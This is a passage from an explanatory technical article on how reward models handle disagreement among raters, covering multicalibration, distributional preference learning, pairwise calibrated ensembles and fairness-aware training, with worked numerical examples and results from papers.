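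The result is a list of rules, such as "if the annotator is number 1 and the prediction is in the 0.7 bin, add 0.1". *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes saving the rules and applying them one at a time to new predictions. Applying a rule requires knowing whether the new case belongs to the rule's group. This is easy when the group is a topic, because the prompt shows it, or when predicting a known annotator's next choice. But when a reward model scores a chatbot's answer during reinforcement learning, there is no annotator, and the eventual user may never have rated anything.

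*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of multicalibration that doesn't require anyone to specify the protected groups in advance, although the inputs must still contain something that distinguishes them. Meta uses it in hundreds of production models.

Unlike multiplying score differences by a positive slope, shifting predicted probabilities can change which response is ahead, and the results may not correspond to any set of scores. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The model gives A a 0.60 probability of beating B, B a 0.60 probability of beating C, and A a 0.69 probability of beating C. If a rule subtracts 0.25 from predictions near 0.7, A's probability of beating C falls to 0.44. A is then more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A, which no set of scores can produce.

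### Adding the missing variable

A reward model that takes the rater's group as an input can give the same response a different score for each group, as Parappan and Henao's model does. In the opening example, A's margin over B becomes 2.20 for the larger group and −1.39 for the smaller one. The average log loss falls from 0.62 to 0.38.

A recorded variable that only roughly matches the true one helps much less. With a demographic label that matches the rater's true group 80% of the time, the loss falls only to 0.54, which is about a third of the possible improvement. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* that the benefit of knowing people's beliefs splits exactly into a part that such labels capture and a part that comes from differences in belief among people with the same label.

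One method trains a language model to list the beliefs people might hold about a question, estimate how common each is, and predict how people who hold it would answer. During training, Bayes' rule divides each observed answer among the beliefs likely to have produced it. If two beliefs are equally common and their holders choose an answer 80% and 20% of the time, that answer counts 0.8 toward the first belief and 0.2 toward the second. The method reduced the distance between predicted and actual answers within annotator groups by up to 44% compared with the strongest alternative. Training used the annotators' group labels, but the model predicts from the question alone.

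Someone must still decide whose context applies. A chatbot could ask the user, guess from the conversation, or use one ranking for everyone. A single ranking requires a rule for combining the groups' preferences. In the admissions example, a majority vote favours leaving out the Pell Grant, but averaging the groups' margins could favour mentioning it if low-income students chose that response consistently enough.

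Averaging margins has its own weakness, because a margin measures how consistently people choose a response, which may differ from how much they have at stake. A group that reliably follows a mild preference can have larger margins than one that answers inconsistently about something important.

The decision is simpler when the missing variable is the judging criterion, because the developer can set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness directly.

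### Distributional preference learning

If the dataset lacks rater identifiers, a developer can still train a model to estimate how much each response's score depends on hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each response an average score μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

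where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1 and 0, the probability is 0.92 if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 0.64 if both are 2.

Their measure of explained variance is

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

If the average scores have a variance of 1 and every σ is 0.5, r² is 0.8, so hidden context accounts for the other 20% of the variation. This is the version whose r² fell to 0.53 when helpfulness and harmlessness data were mixed. A second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores, had an r² of 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.53 for harmlessness and 0.41 for the mixture. Neither version received the criterion as input.

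The differences between datasets are more informative than the values. Choices between one pair of responses determine only the ratio inside Φ, which is the score gap divided by the combined standard deviation. A gap of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives the same probability, 0.69, as a gap of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. The model can distinguish these cases only by generalising from other comparisons. It also treats the scores of A and B as independent draws, although the same person judged both. Noise widens the distributions just as disagreement does.

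The spread of a response's score distribution can also change rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its average. A response with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 then scores −1.33, which ranks it below a response with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which scores 0.03. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one.

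| Model trained on both criteria | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The fixed-score model's rate fell by more than half without loss of accuracy. However, both distributional models did worse than the standard model when they used average scores, so the fair comparison is between 13.4% and 25.1%. Low percentiles suit safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject a response. For matters of taste, they would penalise anything a small minority dislikes.

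### Pairwise calibrated ensembles

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) represents disagreement with several weighted reward functions. If functions with a total weight of 0.7 score A above B, the ensemble predicts that 70% of annotators prefer A. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares is at most ε. Unlike ordinary calibration, this definition does not allow errors on different pairs to cancel.

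An ensemble needs at most 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, to keep its mean squared calibration error within ε. To see why, suppose k annotators are drawn at random and each one's preferences serve as a reward function. If a share p of all annotators prefers A, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of k annotators must do at least as well as the average set. The guarantee is loose for small ensembles. Five functions guarantee a typical error of no more than about 22 percentage points, and guaranteeing 5 points takes 100. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

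A second theorem limits how much weight an ensemble needs to give functions that disagree with annotators unusually often, but the limit is weak when annotators often disagree with each other. For example, it limits the weight of functions that disagree with annotators more than three times as often as the best possible function does. On MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators sided with the majority, so even the best function would disagree with annotators about 37% of the time. Three times that rate is more than 100%, so this limit doesn't apply to any function.

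Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train the first model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, and each later model on the residual, which is the observed share minus the ensemble's prediction. After each addition, they readjust all the weights.

One study trained eight models, based on Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets. Three datasets contained human judgements, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair, and the fourth used scores from other models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single reward model restricted to predicting 0% or 100% for every pair. Improvements tapered off at around six models.

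A Bradley–Terry model can easily meet that standard. If 70% of annotators prefer A, an all-or-nothing prediction has a squared error of at least 0.09, while a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.7 has none. The experiments therefore don't show that ensembles are better calibrated than an ordinary reward model. The advantage of an ensemble is that each function in it has its own consistent ranking, which a developer can use to train a separate language model. A chatbot could then show answers from several of these models, let the user pick a model, or choose one at random in proportion to its weight in the ensemble.

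The functions may not correspond to real groups of people. If half the annotators prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, the shares are the same whether the two halves are the same people or have nobody in common. The method also treats one person who wavers the same as two people who disagree.

### Equal accuracy across groups

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement to training that reward models predict every demographic group's choices equally well, which is a different goal from calibration. The simplest version averages the probability that the model gave to the response each person chose, then penalises differences in this average between groups. A second version compares groups separately on the pairs the model ranked correctly and on those it ranked incorrectly. A third compares groups among people who share a characteristic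 that may legitimately matter, such as age.

A perfectly calibrated model can fail the simplest requirement, that the average probability of the chosen response be equal across groups. Suppose one group chooses the favourite 90% of the time and another 60%, and the model predicts both rates correctly. The average is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in the first group and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in the second. Even if the model gave the second group's favourite a probability of 1, that group's average would rise only to 0.60. To equalise the averages, the model would have to lower its prediction for the first group from 0.9 to 0.625 or less, even though 0.9 is correct.

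Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make a similar point with weather forecasts. If it rains on 80% of days in one city and 20% in another, correct forecasts will give a higher chance of rain on the first city's sunny days than on the second's, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

A reward model can be calibrated for a group even if it has learned only the group's average probability and assigns it to every pair. Lower accuracy for that group than for others can be a sign of this. Collecting more data from the group would then help, but reducing accuracy for the other groups would not.

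Choi and colleagues trained models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. With the simplest requirement, the bias score of Gemma-2-2B on ambiguous questions fell from 14.73 to 6.81, and accuracy barely changed, from 63.91% to 63.20%. But PRISM's groups describe the people who rated the responses, while BBQ's describe the people mentioned in the questions, so the result doesn't establish that the model predicts different raters' choices equally well. Their calibration figures come from census data on employment, where ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.105.

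### Whether to change the reward or report the difference

Residuals alone don't show whether the reward should be adjusted to fit a group's preferences. Two groups' preferences could each differ from a model's predictions by 20 percentage points, with no test finding hidden context that explains either gap. One group might prefer shorter answers, and the other might prefer medical answers that repeat a false belief about vaccines. Adjusting the reward for the first group would give its members better answers, but adjusting it for the second would teach a chatbot to mislead people.

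Developers have to read the responses behind a gap before acting on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend this for responses with widely spread scores, and warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than matching the population's views, although too many refusals make a chatbot less useful.

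Reporting a difference without changing the reward shows users and other developers which groups the model fits poorly, and it doesn't require guessing a user's group. But it leaves the pooled ranking unchanged. In the admissions example, a company could publish the gap for low-income students and still release a chatbot that rarely tells them about the grant.
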